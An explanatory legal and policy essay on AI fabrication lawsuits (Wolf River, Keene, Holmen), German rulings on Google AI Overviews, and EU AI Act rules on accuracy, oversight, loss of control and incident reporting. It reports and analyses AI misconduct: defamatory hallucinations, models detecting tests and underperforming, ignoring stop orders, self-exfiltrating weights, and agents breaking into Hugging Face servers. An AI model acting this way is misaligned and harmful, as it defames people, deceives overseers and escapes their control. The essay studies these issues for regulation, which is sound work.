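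Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, has the clearest claim to a financial loss. It is suing Google over AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown above search results. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, the company alleges that customers cancelled contracts after reading in Google search results that it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. The company says the government had never sued it, and that none of the pages Google cited contained the claim. One cancelled contract was allegedly worth $150,000. Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million.

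The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) considers the case considerably stronger than some earlier ones because of these losses and because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure. If it is not, it would not have to prove actual malice, and liability would probably depend on whether Google was negligent. No court had addressed that question by January 2026, when a federal judge returned the case to Minnesota state court because Google had moved it to federal court too late.

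James Keene, whose work as an FBI informant inspired the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google in Illinois. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene alleges that AI Overviews falsely described him as serving a life sentence, at one point for the murder of three women, and cited a Wikipedia article that contained no such claim. A federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed in September 2026. In October, Keene filed an amended complaint alleging that the false statements continued into late September, long after he told Google about them.

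According to Mealey's *Google* (2026), Google had argued in January, in what appears to be the same case, that its disclaimers would stop ordinary users from believing that AI Overviews conveyed facts. This argument is bolder than OpenAI's in *Walters* because it would apply to anyone who uses the search engine, including people with no reason to suspect the particular answer.

### German rulings on AI Overviews

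In May 2026, a regional court in Munich rejected much the same argument in a case where a publishing house and its subsidiary sought an injunction (LG München I, 2026). When someone typed in the publisher's name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview for that search began with "yes" and linked the publishers to dubious business practices and subscription traps. It had mixed them up with other companies.

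The court prohibited Google from repeating most of the statements and set a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It awarded no damages, because the publishers had asked only for an injunction. This matters for the comparison with the American cases because, under the German rule that the court applied, a person who directly causes an unlawful interference must stop it whether or not they were at fault. Google's liability therefore did not depend on what it knew about fabrication in general.

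The main question was whose statement the overview was. A search engine that merely lists other people's pages generally has to act only after learning of an obvious violation. The court held that an AI Overview is Google's own statement because it arranges and evaluates material in its own words, with headings and advice, and because this one contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. No linked page connected the publishers with the other companies, and the first source listed did not mention the publishers.

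Google's position was weaker in this case because the output was a hallucination, in the sense of having no basis in its sources. If Google had accurately summarised a defamatory article, it could at least have tried to blame the article's author. The court observed that people harmed by an invented claim cannot sue the owners of the linked pages, who never made it, which would leave nobody responsible if Google were not.

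Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a false statement doesn't become lawful just because a reader could disprove it with more research. German courts already apply this rule to headlines that make sense without the article. The overview was complete in itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that if people distrusted overviews and checked every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

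That leaves some doubt about the effect of a prominent warning placed directly above the text. The court's remark about the missing hint suggests that such a warning could influence how readers understand an answer, but its broader reasoning suggests that the warning wouldn't excuse a specific false accusation.

The court did not need to decide whether Google should have to check a statement only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's online form. In its view, Google could have compared the overview with the linked pages but had not. By the time of the judgment Google was showing different overviews, but the court still saw a risk that the old claims would return.

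The court required Google to prove that the accusations damaging the publishers' reputation were true, whereas an American claimant generally has to prove that a statement is false. But the court refused to prohibit the statement that the publishers worked with a debt-collection company, because it was not damaging enough to shift the burden and the publishers had offered no evidence that it was untrue.

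The ruling was not yet final when Connor reported on it for Deutsche Welle. *Google to challenge German ruling* (Foo, 2026) confirmed in June that Google would appeal.

Four days after the Munich judgment, a regional court in Berlin ruled for Google in a trademark case over AI Overviews. A perfume company had objected to AI texts that directed users to sellers of cheaper imitations. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains that the court found users would see the texts as a search format and not as Google's own advertising. Each statement had a supporting link to a search result. The two cases involve different laws, so they don't conflict directly, but in both it mattered how far the AI text went beyond its sources. An accurate summary may help a company in court because it is grounded in its sources, even if someone objects to its content.

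### Fabrication as inaccurate personal data

The Munich publishers could not use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, because it protects individuals and not companies. An individual can treat a fabrication about them as inaccurate personal data. EU product liability law would not have compensated the publishers for damage to their reputation, because it covers only harms such as injury, property damage and lost data.

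In March 2025 noyb, a data protection group based in Vienna, complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian. Holmen had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it described him as a convicted murderer who had killed two of his sons and tried to kill a third. The crimes were invented, but the answer mixed them with correct details such as his home town and the number and sex of his children. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model, and to fine the company.

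The complaint relies on Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate and organisations to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data. This route avoids several of the obstacles in *Walters*. Holmen doesn't have to show that another person read or believed the answer, that OpenAI acted with malice, or that he lost money.

According to noyb, a small disclaimer cannot make up for inaccurate data. A taskforce of European data protection authorities had taken a similar position on ChatGPT in May 2024, when it considered warnings useful for transparency but not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle. Both views fit the law's wording, which concerns whether the data is accurate, not how readers interpret it.

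It is hard to determine what the company has to correct. A language model may assemble a sentence about a murder only when a user asks, without storing a wrong entry for Holmen that somebody could change, as a database might. OpenAI could argue that it has taken every reasonable step if it blocks the answer or lets the model look up the facts. By the time of the complaint, later versions of ChatGPT, which could search the web, had stopped giving the false account. noyb argued that the incorrect information could still be inside the model, where Holmen could not check whether it had been removed. It is unclear whether the Norwegian authority has ruled on the complaint.

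### Whether a warning protects the company

*Walters* is the only one of these rulings that clearly supports the view that developers are protected if they disclose that their chatbots fabricate. AEI sees a benefit in this protection, because it gives companies a reason to be open about their products' faults. If every warning counted as an admission of negligence, lawyers would advise companies to write fewer of them. Treating known fallibility as fault would also make developers liable for every damaging error, however careful they had been, because any general-purpose chatbot will sometimes be wrong.

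The Munich court rejected the argument that users' general knowledge protects a company from liability, at least when a chatbot gives a self-contained answer without a warning. *Moffatt* supports the same conclusion, since the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check the company's statements. But neither the court nor the tribunal held that knowing a chatbot fabricates proves negligence. The Munich court did not need to find negligence, and the Canadian tribunal found it without asking what Air Canada knew about chatbots. The Delaware ruling leaves both questions open until there is evidence, and the decision in Wolf River's case concerned only a deadline.

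The protective view is weaker in defamation cases than in disputes with customers. A user who accepts the terms of service has had a chance to read the warning, but the person whom the output calls a murderer has agreed to nothing and suffers if readers disregard the warning. A general notice that output may be wrong also doesn't help readers tell which sentence is wrong. If most of a chatbot's answers are correct, it is reasonable to believe most of them.

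The claimants' view is also incomplete, because foreseeable harm does not by itself show that a reasonable company would have done more. Walters had almost no evidence of this. A better-prepared claimant could start from the research of Kalai and colleagues on why models guess, then test whether the same model, with a different setting or instruction, would have declined to answer questions about obscure people's criminal records. If it would have, the developer would have to explain why it chose otherwise, and could not do so by pointing to its general warning.

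Specific notice is easier to prove. Once someone has told a company that its chatbot keeps falsely accusing a person of a particular crime, the company can no longer say that it knew only about errors in general. Starbuck and Keene both allege that Google received such notice, and the Munich court relied on notice as an alternative ground. Notice has limits, because the model may later reword the falsehood or invent another. But a court can judge what the company did after the complaint without deciding whether to call the output a hallucination, a confabulation or a lie.

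## Conformity assessment and serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Courts usually deal with a false statement after it has caused trouble, but the EU AI Act also applies before a system goes on sale. Apart from separate rules for general-purpose models, its main requirements are for high-risk systems. The high-risk rules don't mention hallucination, confabulation, misalignment or scheming, so a provider has to fit each of these failures under a broader requirement.

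Fabrication comes mainly under Article 15, which requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them in the instructions for use. The Act's list of definitions doesn't include accuracy or robustness, but robustness roughly means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies. A system that invents dates when it summarises letters has an accuracy problem, and it also has a robustness problem if it does so only when the scan is blurred.

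Loss of control comes under Article 14, on human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to disregard or override its output and bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. The design must also help them notice when they are relying on the system too much. A system that kept running after someone pressed the stop button in testing would fail Article 14 even if nobody was hurt.

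Goal-directed misbehaviour fits the high-risk requirements less easily. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amending law, lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that those requirements address. The nearest requirement is probably consistent performance, since a scheming system would behave well in tests and differently in use, but an assessor who relied on those tests would see only the good behaviour. The omnibus also mentions "Agentic AI", as a type of system rather than a way of failing, in a list of technologies that assessment bodies use when they apply for official designation.

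### From risk management to the CE marking

A provider first has to work out whether its system is high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, biometrics and decisions on public benefits. Annex I covers products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. AI in this second group is generally high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. The omnibus narrowed "safety component" to exclude AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

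The provider sets up a risk management process. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard from two of the European standards bodies, treats risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. The provider identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, reduces them, and decides whether what remains is acceptable. It must consider foreseeable misuse, including misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems. The draft requires "objective criteria" for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels", so the provider chooses those levels.

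Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test systems against metrics and thresholds that they have defined in advance and that suit the system's intended purpose. The draft standard also requires evaluation to take the context of use into account. This gives an assessor some grounds to object to an unrealistically easy test, such as one that measures accuracy on neatly typed letters when the system will mostly read handwriting.

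The provider records the AI system's design, metrics, test results and risk management in the technical documentation. It also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing, monitoring and correcting its products. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, describes the quality management system and the conformity assessment as the two means of ensuring compliance.

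Who carries out the assessment under Article 43 depends on the system:

- **Annex III uses other than biometrics.** The provider assesses itself. No outside body checks the choice of metric before the system goes on sale.
- **Biometrics.** A notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated, carries out the assessment unless the provider has applied harmonised standards in full. A provider that has done so can choose to assess itself.
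- **Annex I products.** The provider follows the procedure in the product's own safety law, with the AI requirements added. Some of these laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. Under the omnibus, it can do this for a high-risk AI product only if it has also applied standards, or the Commission's substitute specifications, that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

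The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking. A substantial modification means a new assessment.

### Standards for accuracy, robustness and risk management

Under Article 40, a system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to conform to the requirements the standard covers. For some systems, following the standard also allows the provider to self-assess.

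Harmonised standards cover very little so far. The Commission asked for them in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had completed only one, EN 18286. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports that the standard took effect on 14 October, when the EU cited it in the Official Journal.

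EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls a "fundamental step towards regulatory compliance", concerns quality management. A company could therefore follow it faithfully, with good procedures for choosing and reviewing an accuracy metric, and still get no presumption that its system is accurate or that people can stop it.

The risk management draft and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), which covers automatic event logging, both went out for public comment in May 2026. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité, lists a human oversight standard as still in development.

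The standard on accuracy is further behind. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project record from Germany's standards institute, shows that in May 2025 the committee planned a joint part on accuracy and robustness. DIN now has a separate record for accuracy alone, with a start date of 4 August 2026, two days after the original deadline for many high-risk systems to comply. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives the planned scope as "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance for accuracy of AI systems", for any sector. A standard this broad is unlikely to set a minimum accuracy level for specific uses such as tumour detection or benefits claims.

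The Luxembourg list has no European standard devoted to robustness, but it includes an international series on neural network robustness and an unfinished international standard on evaluating the accuracy of language-processing systems. The unfinished standard seems closest to a test for fabrication, but following an international standard creates no presumption of conformity unless the European standards bodies adopt it and the EU cites it.

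To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided to let some delayed drafts skip the final vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary, and says the earlier comment stage stays open to all national members and stakeholders. If the response at that stage is positive, however, the committee leaves the comments for the next version. A patients' group could rightly object that a draft's idea of accuracy ignores invented facts, and still not change the first version, which companies would be using when the rules start to apply.

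According to the law firm CMS, several members of the technical committee warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The European Ombudsman, which handles complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 27 November 2026).

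### Who decides what is accurate enough

Critics say that while the standards are unfinished, the companies the Act regulates define its most important terms. Until a standard for accuracy is ready, each provider decides what an "appropriate level" is, how to measure it and, for most Annex III systems, whether its system meets it. Part of this criticism will still apply once the standards are finished if the final text on risk management still lets providers decide how much risk is acceptable.

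One argument for general terms is that they adapt better. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, and a list of failures from that year would probably have missed invented citations and agents that ignore instructions, both of which are covered by "accuracy" and "human oversight". The risk management draft also refers to the "state of the art", which it explains as what is currently and generally accepted as good practice, so a level of error that was acceptable in 2026 may not be acceptable in 2030. The omnibus applies similar reasoning to monitoring products after sale. It replaces a binding template for the monitoring plan with a voluntary one, due by September 2027, partly so that providers can tailor the plan to their organisation.

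This is a good argument against fixed pass marks, but a weaker one against common categories. A standard could require the provider of any system that writes text to report unsupported statements separately, without setting a limit on them. Providers would keep their flexibility, and buyers and authorities could see what the headline figure omits.

### What counts as a serious incident

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk systems on the market to report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. Article 3(49) defines four categories of serious incident, covering harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, and property or the environment.

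The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is the most detailed official reading of Article 73. The Commission took comments on the draft until 7 November 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have issued one. The draft leaves a blank where an example about medical devices should go. Even a final version would only be guidance, and the courts could read the Act differently.

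| Harm | How the draft reads it | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|---|
| Death | No further test | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health | Can include a hospital stay, temporary impairment of a body function or a serious psychological illness | 15 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Can include the loss of essential records that nobody can reliably restore | 2 days |
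| Infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | Only significant interference on a large scale | 15 days |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | For property, damage that leaves it unfit for its purpose and exceeds 5% of the purchase price | 15 days |

These are maximum periods, counted from when the provider becomes aware of the serious incident. The provider must report immediately if it can, and it may send an incomplete report first. The two-day limit also applies to any serious incident that is a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states.

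A serious incident also requires an "incident or malfunctioning". The draft interprets malfunctioning broadly, to include any failure to perform as intended or to reach the performance stated in the technical documentation. Its examples include misclassification, a large drop in accuracy and unexpected behaviour. A fabrication or a disobeyed instruction would therefore usually satisfy this part of the definition, and the dispute would be about harm and causation.

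The words "directly or indirectly" extend causation to harm that comes about through somebody else's decision. The draft's basic test is whether the harm would have occurred without the incident, though a reasonable likelihood of a link is enough. In one example, an AI system misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on it and the patient is harmed. The link counts even though the AI did not treat the patient. The draft excludes incidents that result from unexpected errors by users, and a provider might try to use this exclusion whenever a professional failed to catch the AI's mistake. That argument should usually fail, because the draft's examples include professionals who missed such mistakes, and under Article 14 providers should expect people to rely too much on AI.

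Loss of control without a listed harm is not reportable under this definition. For example, if an AI system managing a water network ignored its operators for an hour but left no lasting damage, the disruption would not be irreversible. Even lasting damage might not be reportable under the AI Act, because where infrastructure operators already report such incidents under other EU laws, the draft requires Article 73 reports only for infringements of fundamental rights.

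### When the rules apply

The omnibus moves the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. Machinery is now treated separately, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by 2 August 2028.

The omnibus postponed Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, but not the reporting duty in Article 73, which has applied since 2 August 2026. A provider can therefore argue that the duty does not yet apply to any system. The argument looks strong because the amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption extends to new units of the same type and model, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

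Replacing the language model inside a product would probably count as a significant change, though the omnibus doesn't say so. If it does count, many AI products would lose the exemption quickly.

### An invented fact in a benefits decision

Suppose that in 2028 a city buys a system to help decide disability benefit claims, a use listed in Annex III. The system reads each claimant's file, writes a summary for the caseworker and recommends approval or refusal. One summary states that a woman with epilepsy went back to full-time work in March. Her file contains no record of this. The caseworker refuses the claim.

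The provider's instructions declare an accuracy of 96%, meaning that the system's recommendations matched those of experienced caseworkers in 96% of past cases. Suppose 8% of its summaries contain an invented fact, and a quarter of those summaries lead to a wrong recommendation. If the city decides 20,000 claims a year, 1,600 summaries contain an invented fact and 400 people get a wrong recommendation because of one. Those 400 cases are 2% of the total, which is within the declared 4% of errors, so the declared figure is still true.

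A metric based on the part of NIST's definition about divergence from the input would instead count summaries with statements that the file does not support. The provider would then have to declare a rate of 8% or reduce it.

The conformity assessment does not correct the choice, since the provider assesses itself. Its risk file might list "wrong recommendation" as a hazard, set an acceptable rate of 5% and record a pass at 4%. If the file listed invented facts as a separate hazard, the provider would need to set a limit for them and probably add a safeguard, such as a link from each statement to the page that supports it. The links would also help with human oversight. The caseworker can overrule the system, but without links she has to read the whole case file to know when she should, and the summary is meant to save her from that.

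The refusal may not be reportable. Under the draft's interpretation, the invention is an incident and indirectly caused the refusal, but the claimant must also have suffered one of the listed harms. A refused payment doesn't fit the draft's tests for harm to property, which concern damaged things. If she loses her home carer as a result, has a seizure alone and spends a week in hospital, that is serious harm to health, and the provider must report it within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if she dies. In either case, someone has to establish that a carer would probably have prevented the harm.

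The Act's wording matters most in the fundamental rights limb, which refers to an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, without the word "serious". Data protection is one of those rights, and the GDPR, the law behind Holmen's complaint about ChatGPT, requires personal data to be accurate. On a literal reading, one invented job in one file could be a serious incident if it breached the GDPR. The Commission's draft excludes such cases by requiring significant interference on a large scale, so that authorities don't receive reports that call for no action.

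That filter is sensible, but it depends on somebody noticing the scale. Four hundred wrong recommendations a year might well qualify, particularly if the inventions mostly affected claimants from one ethnic group. Yet each refusal looks like an isolated mistake to the caseworker who made it, and the provider, seeing the 96% figure, has no reason to look for a pattern. The accuracy metric the provider chose before the sale therefore affects what it later has to report. The same records could matter if the claimant sued for damages.

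A provider that has to report an incident normally reports to the national authority. Under the omnibus, it reports to the EU's AI Office instead if it or another company in its group also developed the general-purpose model that the system runs on. The provider must investigate the incident and warn the authorities before changing the system in a way that could obscure the cause. A quick update that stops the fabrications could breach this rule if it also destroys the evidence of how they arose.

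The city also has a duty to tell the provider immediately once it has identified a serious incident. Under the draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours. But the city may not learn that the job was invented until the claimant appeals, perhaps months later.

Different rules would apply if the system were a medical device and its output to a doctor falsely stated that a patient had no allergies. A notified body would normally have assessed the device under medical device law. If the patient ended up in hospital, the harm would meet the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, but the Act limits reports about medical devices to infringements of fundamental rights. The manufacturer would instead report the injury under medical device law, which defines an incident more broadly. The definition includes inadequate information from the manufacturer, so a misleading accuracy figure in the instructions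 might count by itself. Medical device law also covers incidents that might have led to death or a serious deterioration in health, so the manufacturer might still have to report the false statement if a nurse spotted it just before an injection. In the benefits case, the provider would have nothing to report if a caseworker caught the invented job in time.

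## The EU code of practice's definition of loss of control

Many high-risk systems run on general-purpose models, which the AI Act regulates separately. The strictest rules for these models apply to those "with systemic risk". These are the most advanced models, whose effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society could spread widely and significantly affect the EU market. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

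Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, manage their systemic risks, protect them against cyberattack and report serious incidents, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) summarises. The article doesn't mention loss of control. The definition comes from the EU's voluntary code of practice, whose safety and security chapter dates from July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts led the drafting of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which turns the duties of Article 55 into ten commitments.

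By January 2026 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Aleph Alpha and Mistral had signed the code, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on the Kris Yotam wiki. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had declined to sign, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed.

Article 55 also binds companies that didn't sign the code, but they have to show compliance by other means, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. According to the Commission, signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. They don't get immunity, and the code itself states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

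### Losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model

Appendix 1.4 of the chapter defines loss of control as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Losing any one of these abilities is enough. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent switches off when told to, but keeps double-booking a surgeon however often staff correct it. This fits the definition because staff can't reliably direct the agent, even if they can shut it down and every operation goes ahead on time. The problem would be too small to count as a systemic risk at one hospital, but the same fault might count as one in a model that thousands of hospitals use.

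The word "reliably" makes the standard demanding. A stop button that works nine times out of ten gives people some control, but hardly reliable control. The code does not specify how often control must work to count as reliable.

The definition also leaves unclear whose control counts. A provider may be able to shut down a model in its data centre while a customer cannot stop it from deleting files. If the model is downloadable, anyone running a copy can stop that copy, but nobody can stop all of them.

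The definition then lists what such risks "may emerge from", including misalignment with human intent or values, self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking. These are possible causes, so nobody has to prove misalignment or deception to show that people have lost control. On the wording, a loss of control caused by a defect in the shutdown software would also count.

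Harm matters when the provider estimates the risk, because the code requires it to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm. A provider could therefore accept that its model sometimes ignores orders and still rate the risk as low. Loss of control is still one of four risks that signatories must assess for every model the chapter covers, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For other risks, such as discrimination, the provider first decides whether its model poses a systemic risk.

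### Capabilities and propensities

The code separates what a model can do from what it tends to do. Its list of capabilities includes operating autonomously, planning over long periods, evading human oversight, copying or improving itself, and automating AI research. The list also includes "self-reasoning", for example a model's ability to detect that someone is evaluating it.

The list of propensities includes misalignment with human intent, misalignment with human values, harmful resistance to goal modification, and "colluding" with other AI systems. It also includes "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in a similar position would have. This resembles the test for negligence but applies to the model's conduct rather than the company's.

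The same list includes fabrication, described as a tendency to "hallucinate", produce misinformation or obscure sources. The code therefore treats fabrication and goal-directed misbehaviour as possible sources of risk, and loss of control as a risk in its own right.

The glossary defines deception broadly, as behaviours that "systematically produce false beliefs in others", without mentioning intent. A model that regularly invents convincing citations might count as deceptive under that wording, although the glossary's examples are about evading oversight, such as a model underperforming when it detects a test.

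### What changed from the third draft

The third draft of the code, from March 2025, described loss of control as an inability to oversee and control autonomous models, which might lead to other systemic risks or large-scale threats to safety or security. The final text replaced "oversee and control" with three abilities that a tester can check separately. It also dropped the word "autonomous" and the reference to large-scale threats. The draft presented those threats only as a possible result, but a provider could have cited them to argue that smaller failures did not count as loss of control.

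Some of the changes made the text less explicit. The draft named technical failures and attempts to bypass safeguards among the causes, but the final definition mentions neither. The final list only gives examples of how the risk may arise, so a provider would have a weak argument that ordinary software faults are no longer covered.

### Stricter meanings elsewhere

Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the groups that drafted the code, also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by experts from many countries. Its 2026 edition uses "loss of control" for a much more drastic outcome than the code does, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. An escaped agent that staff noticed and switched off the next day would not qualify, nor would a stolen model that obeys the thief, since somebody still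 controls it.

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a guidance document from September 2025, also treats loss of control largely as a future danger. It describes AI that might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. Laboratories can test whether AI can copy itself, but there is no accepted test for self-awareness. The European code's "self-reasoning" is easier to test, because testers can check whether a model recognises an evaluation without deciding whether it is conscious.

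The stricter meanings suit a discussion of catastrophe, where calling every disobeyed instruction a loss of control would be alarmist. They are less useful to a regulator, because by the time an event met the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, notifying the authorities might not help much.

### From the definition to a test

A provider that signs the code starts by writing scenarios. For example, an agent that manages a company's servers might be told to end a job but instead start another copy of it elsewhere. The provider then tests the model, estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the provider adds safeguards and starts again. It must complete this full process at least before placing a model on the market, and run lighter checks throughout development.

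The code also sets standards for the tests. Evaluators should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, as appropriate, to its written reasoning. They also need enough time, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must take part unless the model is similar to or safer than one already assessed, or the provider has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The evaluators must also document how the test differs from real use, or show in some other way that the results apply to real use.

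If testers order the server agent to stop in 200 trial runs and it stops every time, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, if customers gave such agents 100,000 stop orders a day, the agents might ignore 1,500 of them. Even this calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as in tests. The code addresses this by requiring techniques that minimise the risk of deception during testing, but nobody can guarantee that they work.

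To decide which risks are acceptable, the provider defines measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must add a safety margin and may proceed with development, sale or use only if it finds the risks acceptable. The tiers must refer to capabilities and may also refer to propensities. A provider could therefore set its limit at "able to copy itself to an outside server without help" and ignore how often the model tries to do so.

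Starting with capabilities makes sense because a model that can't copy itself is safe in that respect whatever it tends to do, whereas good behaviour in a test may mislead. Once a model has the capability, its tendencies matter a great deal, and the code leaves the provider to decide how those tendencies affect the tiers.

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, has to enforce definitions that providers partly set for themselves. Companies decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. The criticism is a little too strong for signatories of the code, who must justify their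 acceptance criteria and keep records of key decisions for the AI Office, but it holds for what the public can see, which is at most a summary.

By the time the model reaches the market, the provider must send the AI Office a model report with its results, its reasons for proceeding, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the server agent ignored a stop order in 1% of runs, five samples would have about a 5% chance of including one of those runs. The provider must separately hand over any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk. The AI Office can also ask for more samples, but it must first realize that it needs them.

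A company must file a model report only if it sells or releases the model, so a model used only inside its own laboratories never needs one. The company's general safety framework must still take account of models it is developing or using.

### What signatories must report

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", in the words that act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes. The code turns this into deadlines for a first report, counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved:

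| What the model's involvement led to | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

Reasonable suspicion that the model was involved, even indirectly, is enough to require a report. Unresolved incidents need an update at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of resolution. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

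The five-day deadline has no counterpart in the Article 73 rules for high-risk systems. The code's examples of incidents subject to it are cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's weights, the learned numbers in the model. The glossary defines exfiltration as access to or transfer of the weights from secure storage by the model or an unauthorised actor. If a model copied its weights to a rented server and engineers deleted the copy an hour later, the provider would still have to report it within five days.

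A lawyer could challenge even that example, because the glossary gives priority to the AI Act's definitions, and the Act's list of harms in Article 3(49) doesn't include cybersecurity breaches. On a strict reading, an escape that caused none of the listed harms would not be a "serious incident" and would not have to be reported. The five-day tier would then apply to very few incidents, which counts against this reading. A signatory that relied on it would also be in an awkward position, having promised to follow the code.

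Loss of control has no reporting tier of its own. The scheduling agent that ignores corrections fits the definition in Appendix 1.4, but the hospital's supplier has nothing to report until this behavior leads to one of the harms in the table. The code treats cases that stop short of those harms as near misses, which can require a signatory to update its model report or reassess its safety framework. The AI Office may therefore learn of a near miss eventually, but the code sets no deadline in days.

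The only deadline for a company outside the code is "without undue delay". *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, lists Meta's Muse Spark among the models that got into outside systems during evaluations in the summer of 2026. If Meta still had not signed the code by then, the five-day limit did not apply to it.

### A break-in by a model that nobody has released

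The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face seems to fall clearly within the five-day tier, since OpenAI's agents ran code on another company's servers and downloaded private files. It is less clear whether Article 55 covered the model at all, because the model that "had the broadest confirmed role in the incident" was a research model for internal use only, according to OpenAI's technical report (quoted in Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

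The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes research models that have not reached the market, and its definition of a provider covers only companies that place a model on the market. In the 虎嗅网 article, Zhang Ying argues that the two definitions leave a gap, because the law is written for finished products while the danger arose during testing. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry similarly called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped test agent as having been put into service, in an interview reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

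An unnamed Commission official disagreed in the same coverage, saying that the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase but that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

The Commission's position makes sense as policy, because the exclusion protects research and people in the outside company never agreed to take part in it. It is harder to defend as an interpretation of the text. The exclusion depends on the model's purpose and whether it had reached the market, not on where its effects were felt, and an escape does not obviously change the model's purpose or place it on the market.

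However, Andrš argues that the Act may still cover models a company never releases publicly, so providers can't count on keeping a model in-house to exempt it. The wording about the "broadest" role also implies that other models took part. If one of them was already on the EU market, even a small part in the incident could have been enough to require a report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

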